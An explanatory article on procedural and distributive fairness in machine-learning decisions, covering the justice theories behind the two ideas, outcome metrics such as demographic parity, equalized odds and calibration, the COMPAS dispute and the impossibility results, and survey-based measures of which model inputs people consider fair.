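# Procedural and distributive fairness in machine learning, and how each is measured

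## What fair process and fair outcome mean for a model

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or bail. A model's results can be unfair if, for example, women get loans less often than men. Its process can also be unfair if the same fact counts for more in one applicant than in another. Researchers use *distributive fairness* to mean that a model's decisions or errors are equal across groups, and *procedural fairness* to mean that the decision process treats the groups equally. A model can have either kind of fairness without the other.

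### One lender, two rules

The lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and grades each applicant's income from 1 to 3. Group A is richer. Under the *common rule*, the lender approves all applicants at level 3 and no others. Under the *bonus rule*, the lender adds one point to the income level of each applicant from B, then approves anyone whose total is 3 or more.

| Income level | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Common rule | Bonus rule |
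|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | refuse all | refuse all |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | refuse all | refuse A, approve B |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | approve all | approve all |
| Approval rate | | | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 60% |

The common rule leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, so it is distributively unfair when judged by approval rates. Approving level 2 as well would raise the rates to 80% and 60% but leave the gap unchanged. The process is still even-handed in the sense that applicants with the same income get the same decision whichever group they belong to.

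The bonus rule closes the gap in approval rates but creates unequal treatment at level 2. The lender refuses twenty people from A and approves twenty people from B with the same income, solely because of their group. There may be a good reason for the bonus, such as making up for past exclusion. Whether that reason is good enough is a moral and legal question outside the two definitions, which cover only approval rates and the treatment of people with equal incomes.

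Comparing approvals and refusals also misses part of the difference. Under the bonus rule, a level-3 applicant from B scores 4 and a level-3 applicant from A scores 3, but both get the loan. At level 1 the scores are 2 and 1, and both are refused. The lender therefore scores the two groups differently at every income level, but the decisions differ at only one. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) start with a similar example in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. Two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and both receive credit, so comparing the decisions would not reveal that the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously in favour of the other.

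### The parts of a model

Each of the lender's rules is a *classifier*, a function that takes facts about a person and returns one of a fixed set of answers, here approve or refuse. The facts are its *inputs*, or features. A real lender with thousands of applicants and dozens of inputs seldom writes the function by hand. *Do the Ends Justify the Means?* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers start from past cases with a recorded answer, called the *label*. They fit the classifier to most of these cases and hold some back to check its predictions.

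What a classifier learns depends on what its label records. In Morse and colleagues' mortgage example, the label is the bank's own past decision on each applicant, so a classifier that predicts it well has learned to imitate the bank's staff, including their prejudices. The label could instead record whether the borrower repaid, but the bank can observe repayment only for people it lent to.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses $x$ for a person's inputs, $y$ for the label (0 or 1), $f$ for the classifier and $\hat{y} = f(x)$ for its prediction. It uses $s$ for the *protected attribute*, which marks the person's group and which many papers call the sensitive attribute. Computer scientists mostly took their list of protected attributes, such as race, sex, age and disability, from anti-discrimination law. Morse and colleagues think this is a sensible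 start, but point out that law lags behind technology and public opinion, and that the field has no accepted way to settle doubtful cases.

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs often fails to make a process fair, because other inputs, called *proxies*, can carry information about it. If the lender gave the bonus point to residents of certain postcodes where nearly everyone belongs to B, no input would name the group, but the scores would hardly change. Morse and colleagues describe a real case at Amazon, whose developers found that a recruitment model trained on ten years of mostly male applications marked down graduates of all-women's colleges. To have a case where the truth is known, Wang and colleagues built a proxy into an artificial dataset. They coded the groups 0 and 1 and drew the proxy from a narrow bell curve centred on that code, so its value nearly always reveals the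 group.

Income is a weak proxy for group in the lender's data. Of the 100 applicants at income level 3, 60 belong to A, and of the 60 at level 1, 40 belong to B. The common rule uses this proxy, and applying it identically to everyone does not settle whether income is a proper basis for lending.

### Where the distinction comes from

Social psychologists studied fair outcomes before fair process. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt traces the work on outcomes to J. Stacy Adams, who showed in 1965 that people compare the ratio between what they put in and what they get out with someone else's, and feel fairly treated when the two match.

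Research on fair process began with the law. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes and published their results in 1975. Their scheme, which Greenberg (1987) describes in *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories*, divides a dispute into a stage for presenting evidence and a stage for deciding. *Process control* is the power to select and develop the evidence, and *decision control* is the power to settle the outcome. An American or British judge has decision control but leaves most of the evidence to the parties, whereas a judge in the inquisitorial courts of continental Europe controls both. Thibaut and Walker predicted that people would be more satisfied, and would think the verdict fairer, when the disputants kept process control. Many experiments with simulated trials supported this prediction. People who had a voice in the proceedings tended to be more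 willing to accept even a decision that went against them.

Gerald Leventhal came to the subject from the allocation of rewards, and in 1980 he proposed six rules that a fair procedure should satisfy. In the summary by Morse and colleagues they come to this:

- *Consistency*: the procedure is uniform across people and over time.
- *Bias suppression*: the decision maker is impartial and has no favourites.
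- *Accuracy*: the decision rests on valid information of good quality.
- *Correctability*: people can challenge a flawed decision and have it put right.
- *Representativeness*: the procedure takes account of the needs and concerns of everyone affected.
- *Ethicality*: the procedure conforms to moral standards.

*Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* applies these rules to airports. Its example of consistency is an airport that uses the same open criteria for every household when it pays for noise insulation. People seem to value consistency more steadily than the other five rules. Greenberg cites role-playing studies in which participants rated it the most important part of a fair procedure. Greenberg also cites a 1986 study by Edith Barrett-Howard and Tom Tyler, in which consistency was very important across many situations and relationships, while the importance of the other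 rules varied with the setting.

Greenberg classified these theories along two axes, under the name "organizational justice". The first separates *content*, what people receive, from *process*, how that is decided. The second separates reactive theories, about how people respond to unfairness, from proactive ones, about how they try to bring fairness about. Adams's is a reactive theory of content, and Thibaut and Walker's is a reactive theory of process. Leventhal worked on proactive theories of both. Machine-learning researchers kept the first axis and made little use of the second.

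People only partly separate their judgments of process and outcome. Colquitt describes a 1989 survey in which Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky asked employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. Views about the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor and commitment to the firm, while views about the amount better predicted satisfaction with pay. But across studies the two judgments correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6, so people who think the outcome is fair tend to think well of the process too.

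In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked when a fair process is enough to make its result fair. Under *pure procedural justice*, there is no separate standard for the right result, so whatever a fair procedure yields is just. *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* gives the usual example of a fair gamble, where the final holdings are just if the dice are honest and the players willing. Where a separate standard does exist, Rawls called procedural justice perfect if some procedure is sure to meet the standard, and imperfect if none is. Having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece is an example of the perfect kind. A criminal trial is imperfect because even a well-run court sometimes convicts the innocent.

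Popoola and Sheppard count pure procedural justice among the roots of the work on models, but it fits only loosely. A lender's rule can be judged by a separate standard, whether the borrower repays, and no rule predicts repayment without error. That makes lending more like the trial than the gamble. If so, applying one rule to everybody is not enough to make the 60% and 40% under the common rule just, and anyone defending them has to address the results as well.

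### What machine-learning researchers took over

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the organisational literature to the design of models when most technical work on fairness dealt only with outcomes. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) used the same literature to study how people judge algorithmic decisions, and took procedural justice to concern the "processes, logic and deliberation behind a decision". In 2021, Morse and colleagues reviewed five popular fairness criteria and found that designers had still aimed them mainly at outcomes.

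Wang and colleagues give the most explicit definition of procedural fairness for a model, as the "internal decision process or logic of the model without any prejudice or ..." towards any person or group because of inborn or acquired traits. The wording is almost the same as a common definition of fairness in machine learning, but it applies to the process. To make the definition usable, they restate it as a comparison in which similar people should pass through similar decision logic. In the group version, the similar people come from different groups. At level 2, the lender's bonus rule fails this comparison outright.

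This keeps Leventhal's requirement of consistency across persons but omits consistency over time. It also mostly omits voice and the chance of correction. The phrase about prejudice and preference retains some of his requirement to suppress bias.

"Consistency" can mean two things. Morse and colleagues rate every criterion they review as highly consistent because a program carries out its procedure the same way each time. The bonus rule is also highly consistent in this sense, since the lender adds the point for every member of B. Wang and colleagues also require the same facts to lead to the same reasoning, whatever the person's group. Automation ensures the first kind of consistency but does nothing to ensure the second, so a firm can't rebut a charge of procedural unfairness just by saying that its model "treats everyone by the same formula".

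The shift from people to models also changed what researchers measure. Psychologists treated justice as a perception. Greenberg illustrates this with two studies of workplace grievances in which women obtained better results than men. He argues that the difference was real but could not show that anyone *felt* unfairly treated. Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so testing it is much cheaper than running a survey. But this also weakens a common argument for studying procedural fairness in models. Wang and colleagues, like Morse and colleagues, cite the finding that people will support an unfair outcome when they think the process is fair. Much of the evidence for that finding comes from procedures that gave people a say, whereas a model can be perfectly consistent without giving anyone a say.

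Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues use "outcome fairness" and "process fairness" as synonyms for distributive and procedural fairness. Popoola and Sheppard use "distributional fairness" for equitable results, but also for the way explanation scores are spread across groups. They say a model that reasons differently by group has "procedural bias", which other papers call "procedure-oriented bias", and they equate it with unfairness of explanation. Wang and colleagues instead distinguish whether two groups receive equally good explanations from whether the model decides about both in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the qualifier "algorithmic" gives the word "fairness" no special moral meaning, and writers use "algorithmic fairness" for several different notions.

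Anyone can see how the lender's two rules differ by reading them, but a trained neural network can't be read that way. Wang and colleagues therefore compare two people using feature attributions, which list how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, as a stand-in for the network's decision process. Outcomes are easier to measure. An auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to compare approval rates, and researchers had measures for outcomes years before they had any for process.

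## Outcome metrics, 2010 to 2017

### Approval rates

The simplest outcome metrics compare how often each group receives the favourable decision. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published methods for training classifiers with equal rates in 2010, and researchers call that equality *demographic parity* or *statistical parity*. The *demographic parity gap* is a classifier's distance from it:

$$\mathrm{DP} = \left|\,P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=A) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=B)\,\right|$$

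The demographic parity difference is calculated from only decisions and group membership. It is 0.20 for the lender's common rule and 0 for the bonus rule. For three or more groups, Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit described in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest.

The *selection-rate ratio* uses the same data but divides the lower rate by the higher:

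$$\mathrm{ratio} = \frac{\min_g P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)}{\max_g P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)}$$

This ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, for the common rule and 1 for the bonus rule. The usual pass mark is 0.8, known as the *four-fifths rule*, so the common rule fails. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) traces the four-fifths rule to guidelines on selecting employees that a Californian advisory committee issued in October 1972.

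The same disparity can look small when measured by the gap and large when measured by the ratio. A lender that approves 10% of group A and 4% of group B has a gap of 0.06 but a ratio of 0.4. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 90% have a gap of 0.08 and a ratio of 0.92, while the matching refusal rates of 2% and 10% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.2.

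The common pass mark for the gap is 0.10, a convention of fairness software. Holistic AI's toolkit has a "fair area" of −0.1 to 0.1 for the gap and 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio. The 0.8 matches the four-fifths rule, but the 0.10 does not follow from that rule, which allows a gap of one fifth of the higher rate. That equals 0.10 only when the higher rate is 50%. Whether a ratio falls within the range can also depend on which rate is divided by which. A ratio of 0.82 is inside the range, but its inverse, 1.22, is outside.

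Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, a guide to IBM's fairness toolkit, tell organisations to define their own acceptable thresholds. In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026), the tolerated gap also depends on the application and policy. Calling a model with a gap of 0.09 fair and one with a gap of 0.11 unfair therefore adds no information beyond the difference of two percentage points.

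### Similar people, similar predictions

Equal approval rates leave the lender free to choose *whom* to approve in each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, point out that a firm could reach parity by doing business with the wrong members of a minority, perhaps to prove a point. They proposed a condition on pairs of people instead, now called *individual fairness*. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which a classifier gives person $x$ each outcome, and let $d(x,x')$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair,

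$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x,x')$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

Even the common rule fails this test if neighbouring income levels are 0.5 apart, because a sharp cut-off between levels 2 and 3 raises the chance of approval by 1 across a distance of 0.5. A lender that approved levels 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 0, 0.5 and 1 would pass, but on average it would approve 70 people from A and 50 from B, so the parity gap would still be 0.20. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees parity only when the two groups have nearly the same distribution, as measured by $d$.

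Choosing $d$ is difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example where the distance between two candidates depends partly on the difference in their job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. Whoever writes such a formula has already decided that experience is a proper basis for hiring. Dwork and colleagues considered finding a justified measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the measure and the public to debate it.

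### Error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, looked for a criterion that needs no such measure of similarity. They objected to demographic parity for two reasons. It allows a lender to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which can happen by accident when the training data contain few examples from the second group. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates, because approving exactly the people who would repay would produce different approval rates.

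Their alternative compares people who have the same label. For each group $g$, the *true-positive rate* is the share approved among those who would repay, and the *false-positive rate* is the share approved among those who would not:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=g), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, s=g)$$

A classifier satisfies *equal opportunity* if its true-positive rates are the same across groups, and *equalized odds* if its false-positive rates are also the same. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) reports equalized odds as one number by averaging the differences between two groups in these two rates, while other researchers use the larger difference. Averaging can hide unequal rates if the differences keep their signs, since 0.1 and −0.1 average to zero.

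Both criteria require the true label as well as the decision and the group. Lenders don't have that label for applicants they refused, and in some datasets the label is wrong for everyone. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe an American health-care model that used patients' costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients tend to spend less on care because they face more barriers to getting it. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the model selected for extra care, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. An audit that used cost as the true label could have missed the bias.

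Hardt and colleagues estimated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of defaulting.

| Constraint on the lender | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
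| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because it limited the scores' accuracy for every group to their accuracy for the group they predicted worst. The lender also had to decide some applications by lottery. The figures depend on the 82% break-even point and on this particular score, so they are a better guide to the order of the costs than to their size.

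### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a quarrel about a court score made the choice of metric a public question. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Its tables of counts give these rates for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

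| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica drew its charge of racial bias from the two rows on errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating, while white reoffenders more often had a low one. Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, rejected the charge. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignore the different rates of reoffending in the two groups. The company relied on the last row of the table, where the figures are close. Equality there is called *predictive parity*:

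$$P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, s=A) = P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, s=B)$$

ProPublica answered that about 60% of the higher-risk ratings were indeed correct for both races, but that the mistakes still fell unequally.

Other defenders of COMPAS used *calibration within groups*, which applies to the score itself and needs each person's score, label and group. If a score $r$ is a probability, it is calibrated when, for every value $v$ and every group $g$,

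$$P(y=1 \mid r=v, s=g) = v$$

Among people with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% of each group should turn out to reoffend. COMPAS reports scores from 1 to 10 instead of probabilities, so the test is whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that they roughly did. She also found unequal error rates at every cut-off she tried, including the higher ones that ProPublica's critics preferred.

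The errors matter most when a rating brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the longest sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the shortest to everyone else. If the two sentences differ by twelve months, the false-positive rates in the table mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not.

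*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it does change the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, which Northpointe had relied on.

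### Why the metrics conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by improving the score a little. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that holds in any group. Let $p$ be the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FNR be the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. Then

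$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The identity follows from counting. The correctly flagged people make up a share $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group. Multiplying by $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ gives the share flagged wrongly, and dividing that by $1-p$ gives the false-positive rate, the proportion of people who do not reoffend but are flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless there are no false positives.

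Take two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Group with more reoffending | Group with less reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| FNR | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| FPR | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in the left-hand group are four times as likely to be flagged. The court could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging 12 more people from the right-hand group who would not reoffend. Only 16 of that group's 32 flagged members would then reoffend, so its PPV would fall from 80% to 50%.

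Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They want three things: calibration within groups, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Call those two averages $u$ and $w$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

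$$p\,u + (1-p)\,w = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,w = p\,(1-u)$$

If $u$ and $w$ are the same for both groups, the equation can hold for two different values of $p$ only when $u=1$ and $w=0$, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to risk estimates made by human judges as well as by software.

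The term "distributively fair" therefore has a definite meaning only when the metric is specified. COMPAS nearly satisfies predictive parity. It does not satisfy equalized odds, with differences of about 0.21 in false-positive rates and 0.20 in true-positive rates, or demographic parity, with a gap of 0.24.

### Changing a person's group in a causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, approached the conflict from another side. If belonging to a group affects a person's chance of defaulting or being arrested, they argue, then the label already contains the unfairness, and no way of balancing errors against it will help. Their test is whether a person's prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group:

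$$P\big(\hat{y}_{s\leftarrow A}(U)=c \mid x, s=A\big) = P\big(\hat{y}_{s\leftarrow B}(U)=c \mid x, s=A\big)$$

This must hold for every possible prediction $c$ and every set of inputs $x$, and likewise for people who start in B. $U$ stands for unrecorded background facts, such as how aggressively someone drives. The analyst infers what $U$ is likely to be from the person's record, switches the person's group, and then recalculates everything the group influences, including other inputs.

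Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it never uses race. In a linear version, adding race to the inputs makes the prices fair, because the model can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving the part that comes from aggression.

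Counterfactual fairness can be measured only if the analyst knows what causes what. Kusner and colleagues call the required set of causal equations a strong assumption. Two analysts with the same data but different causal diagrams can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same insurer is fair.

### Equal predictions for different reasons

Individual and counterfactual fairness both compare predictions, although they seem closer to process than approval rates do because they concern how the model treats one person. Suppose every loan file holds two income figures, one from the employer and one from the tax office, and the two always agree. A model that uses the employer's figure for group A and the tax office's figure for group B gives people with equal incomes equal predictions. It passes the individual test if $d$ depends on income, and the counterfactual test if group has no effect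 on income. The model still relies on different facts for the two groups, but this would show in the predictions only if the two figures differed.

Group metrics use only the label, the group and the prediction or score, so Hardt and colleagues call them *oblivious*. The researchers constructed two imaginary cases to show the limits of such metrics. In one, the score combines a person's relevant record with group membership, or with a near-perfect proxy such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score is the person's wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repaying a loan. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. Because label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, every oblivious metric gives the same result for both scores.

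They concluded that neither passing nor failing such a metric proves whether a model is fair. They also warned that an auditor who sees the inputs still can't tell the cases apart without assuming something about what the inputs mean or what causes them.

### Choosing a metric

Chouldechova thinks demographic parity fits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a judge has a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently based on their group. Mahoney and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions behind the choice of metric. A university that believes test scores reflect real ability can use them to compare applicants from different groups, while one that believes the groups are equally able and the test is skewed should not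 treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

More recent work has not settled on a single measure. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty measures and class sixteen as distributive, including individual and counterfactual fairness. Most are defined for one protected attribute with two values. Grouping several ethnic groups into two categories can hide how badly one of them fares. Bian and You also reject the view, which they have encountered among reviewers, that mathematical correctness matters far more than social considerations and that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job. The impossibility results support their position, since the mathematics shows that a choice between measures is necessary but not which one to make.

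*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses how audits should decide whether a classifier passes. Some audits multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a threshold, which makes serious unfairness to small subgroups easy to miss. A gap of 0.40 for 2% of the population counts as 0.008, while a gap of only 0.05 for half the population counts as 0.025. The paper instead proposes a significance test, under which a classifier violates parity if a gap as large as the one observed would be unlikely to arise by chance under equal treatment.

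Such a test accounts for small samples, but it can't show how large a gap is acceptable. With 100 people in each group, the common rule's gap between 60% and 40% would arise by chance about once in 200 times on a standard test. With ten people in each group, the same gap would not be statistically significant. With 10,000 in each, a gap between 51% and 49% would be exactly as significant as the lender's original gap of 20 points.

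## Asking people which inputs are fair, 2016 to 2018

Group metrics don't depend on what a model's inputs mean. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed the first metric for the fairness of a model's decision process. They asked people which inputs a model may fairly use and scored the model by the answers.

### Approval of every input

Let $U$ be the respondents, $F$ the set of inputs a classifier uses, and $U_i$ the respondents who consider input $i$ fair to use. The score is the share of respondents who consider every one of the inputs fair:

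$$\text{feature-apriori fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{i\in F} U_i\right|}{|U|}$$

"Apriori" means that respondents answer before learning how the input affects the results. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is fairer.

Anyone who objects to any one input counts against the whole model, so the score depends on whether the same people object to each input. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts and postcode, and ten people judge the three inputs. In both polls below, seven of the ten approve of each input.

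| Respondents | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | reject all three | reject only income |
| 4 to 6 | approve all three | reject only debts |
| 7 to 9 | approve all three | reject only postcode |
| 10 | approves all three | approves all three |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Average approval is 70% in both polls. With three inputs at 70% each, 0.7 and 0.1 are the highest and lowest scores possible.

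Two further versions allow for people changing their minds when they learn what an input does. *Feature-accuracy fairness* adds the question of whether the input is fair to use if it makes predictions more accurate. *Feature-disparity fairness* asks whether it is fair even if it widens the gap in results between groups. If $U_i^{*}$ is the set of people who accept input $i$ knowing that it has the effect in question, both versions have the form

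$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{i\in F} V_i\right|}{|U|}, \qquad V_i = \begin{cases} U_i^{*} & \text{if input } i \text{ has the effect} \\ U_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the second poll, suppose postcode improves accuracy and respondents 7 to 9 accept it for that reason. Four of the ten respondents now approve of every input, so the accuracy version of the measure is 0.4. If postcode also widens the gap between groups and respondent 10 objects to that, the disparity version is 0.

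The analyst has to decide when an input "has the effect". In 2016 the researchers compared the classifier with and without the input. The same team's *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* instead compared a classifier using only that input with one using no inputs. It counted a rise only if it was at least 5% of the difference between using no inputs and using all of them.

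### The surveys

For the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, choosing workers with a record of reliability. The respondents judged nine inputs from ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County. For the third question, they had to imagine that the input made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment. These are the percentages who answered "fair":

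| Input | No further information | If more accurate | If it widens the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Description of the charge | 86 | 92 | 71 |
| Degree of the charge | 85 | 91 | 69 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65 | 71 | 53 |
| Other juvenile offences | 63 | 69 | 52 |
| Age | 44 | 61 | 32 |
| Sex | 26 | 55 | 24 |
| Race | 21 | 42 | 17 |

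The inputs rank in the same order in all three columns, but their approval levels differ greatly. Approval of using race doubles if it would improve accuracy.

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* surveyed 200 workers about each of two datasets. The first was the Broward County data again. The second covered police stops in New York in 2011, with 30 inputs for predicting whether the person stopped was carrying an illegal weapon. This time the third question was about one group getting more *false* high-risk predictions. Respondents mostly accepted inputs directly related to the prediction, such as suspicion of a violent crime. They were less happy with vaguer ones, such as "acting furtively", and least happy with sex and race.

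### The cost in accuracy

Nine inputs can form 512 different sets, including the empty one. The team trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on every set. The 2016 results include these three classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Apriori score | Accuracy version | Disparity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 55.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
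| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Most accurate | 68.1% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The most accurate classifier used prior offences, two of the juvenile counts, age, sex and race. Average approval of those six inputs was 52%, and even race had 21%, but only 12% of respondents approved of all six. If people had judged each input independently, fewer than 1% would have approved of all six, so most of the people who accepted race must have accepted the other five inputs too.

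Among classifiers with a score above 0.90, the best reached 64.5% accuracy. Requiring high approval therefore lowered accuracy by between three and four percentage points. The best classifier overall was 12.5 points more accurate than one with no inputs.

Trying every set is not feasible for the 30 inputs in the New York data, which form more than a billion sets. The team therefore treated the choice as an optimisation problem:

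$$\max_{F}\ \mathrm{accuracy}(F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\mathrm{fairness}(F) \le t$$

where $t$ is the largest tolerable unfairness. Unfairness has a helpful property here, known as *submodularity*: an input adds at most as much unfairness to a large set as to a smaller one inside it. In the first poll above, postcode on its own loses three people's approval, but adding it to income loses nobody, because the same three have already objected. Fast approximate algorithms exist for functions of this kind. Their guarantees also require accuracy to be submodular, which is only roughly true, so the team checked the answers against exhaustive search and found them close to the best possible. When they turned the problem round and asked for the fairest set above a minimum accuracy, the algorithm sometimes missed the minimum, by 0.006 at most.

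Ranking the inputs by approval and adding them one at a time would not have found the best sets. As the tolerance rose, the best set for Broward County grew from prior offences alone to include charge details and juvenile felonies. At a tolerance of about 0.55, age replaced those additions, because it predicts reoffending well even though many people reject it.

The team also compared the scores with an outcome measure, the sum of the gaps between white and non-white defendants in false-positive and false-negative rates. In both datasets, classifiers with high approval had small gaps. But some classifiers with small gaps had low approval. The most accurate classifier had gaps adding up to only 0.23 but an approval score of 0.12. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* attributes the link between high approval and small gaps to these particular data, in which the inputs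 people approved of carried little information about race. A classifier with no inputs would have full approval and no gaps in any dataset, because it treats everyone alike and has no inputs to object to.

### Why people object to an input

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for the reasons behind these judgments. They surveyed 576 Americans in September and October 2017 about ten topics from the questionnaire behind COMPAS. The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people from a panel chosen to resemble the population. Of the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charge and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% accepted the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% accepted education and behaviour at school. More than half rejected each of five topics,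 although none of the ten is a protected attribute.

The respondents also rated each topic on eight properties:

- how reliable the information is
- how relevant it is
- whether it is private
- whether the person could choose to change it
- whether it causes the behaviour that the court wants to predict
- whether using it would create a vicious cycle
- whether using it would harm protected groups
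- whether it results from belonging to such a group

A simple classifier could predict from these ratings alone whether a respondent would call a topic fair, with 88% accuracy for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" verdict by about 2.5. The two properties concerning protected groups had no significant effect, so most of these objections were about things that parity metrics don't test.

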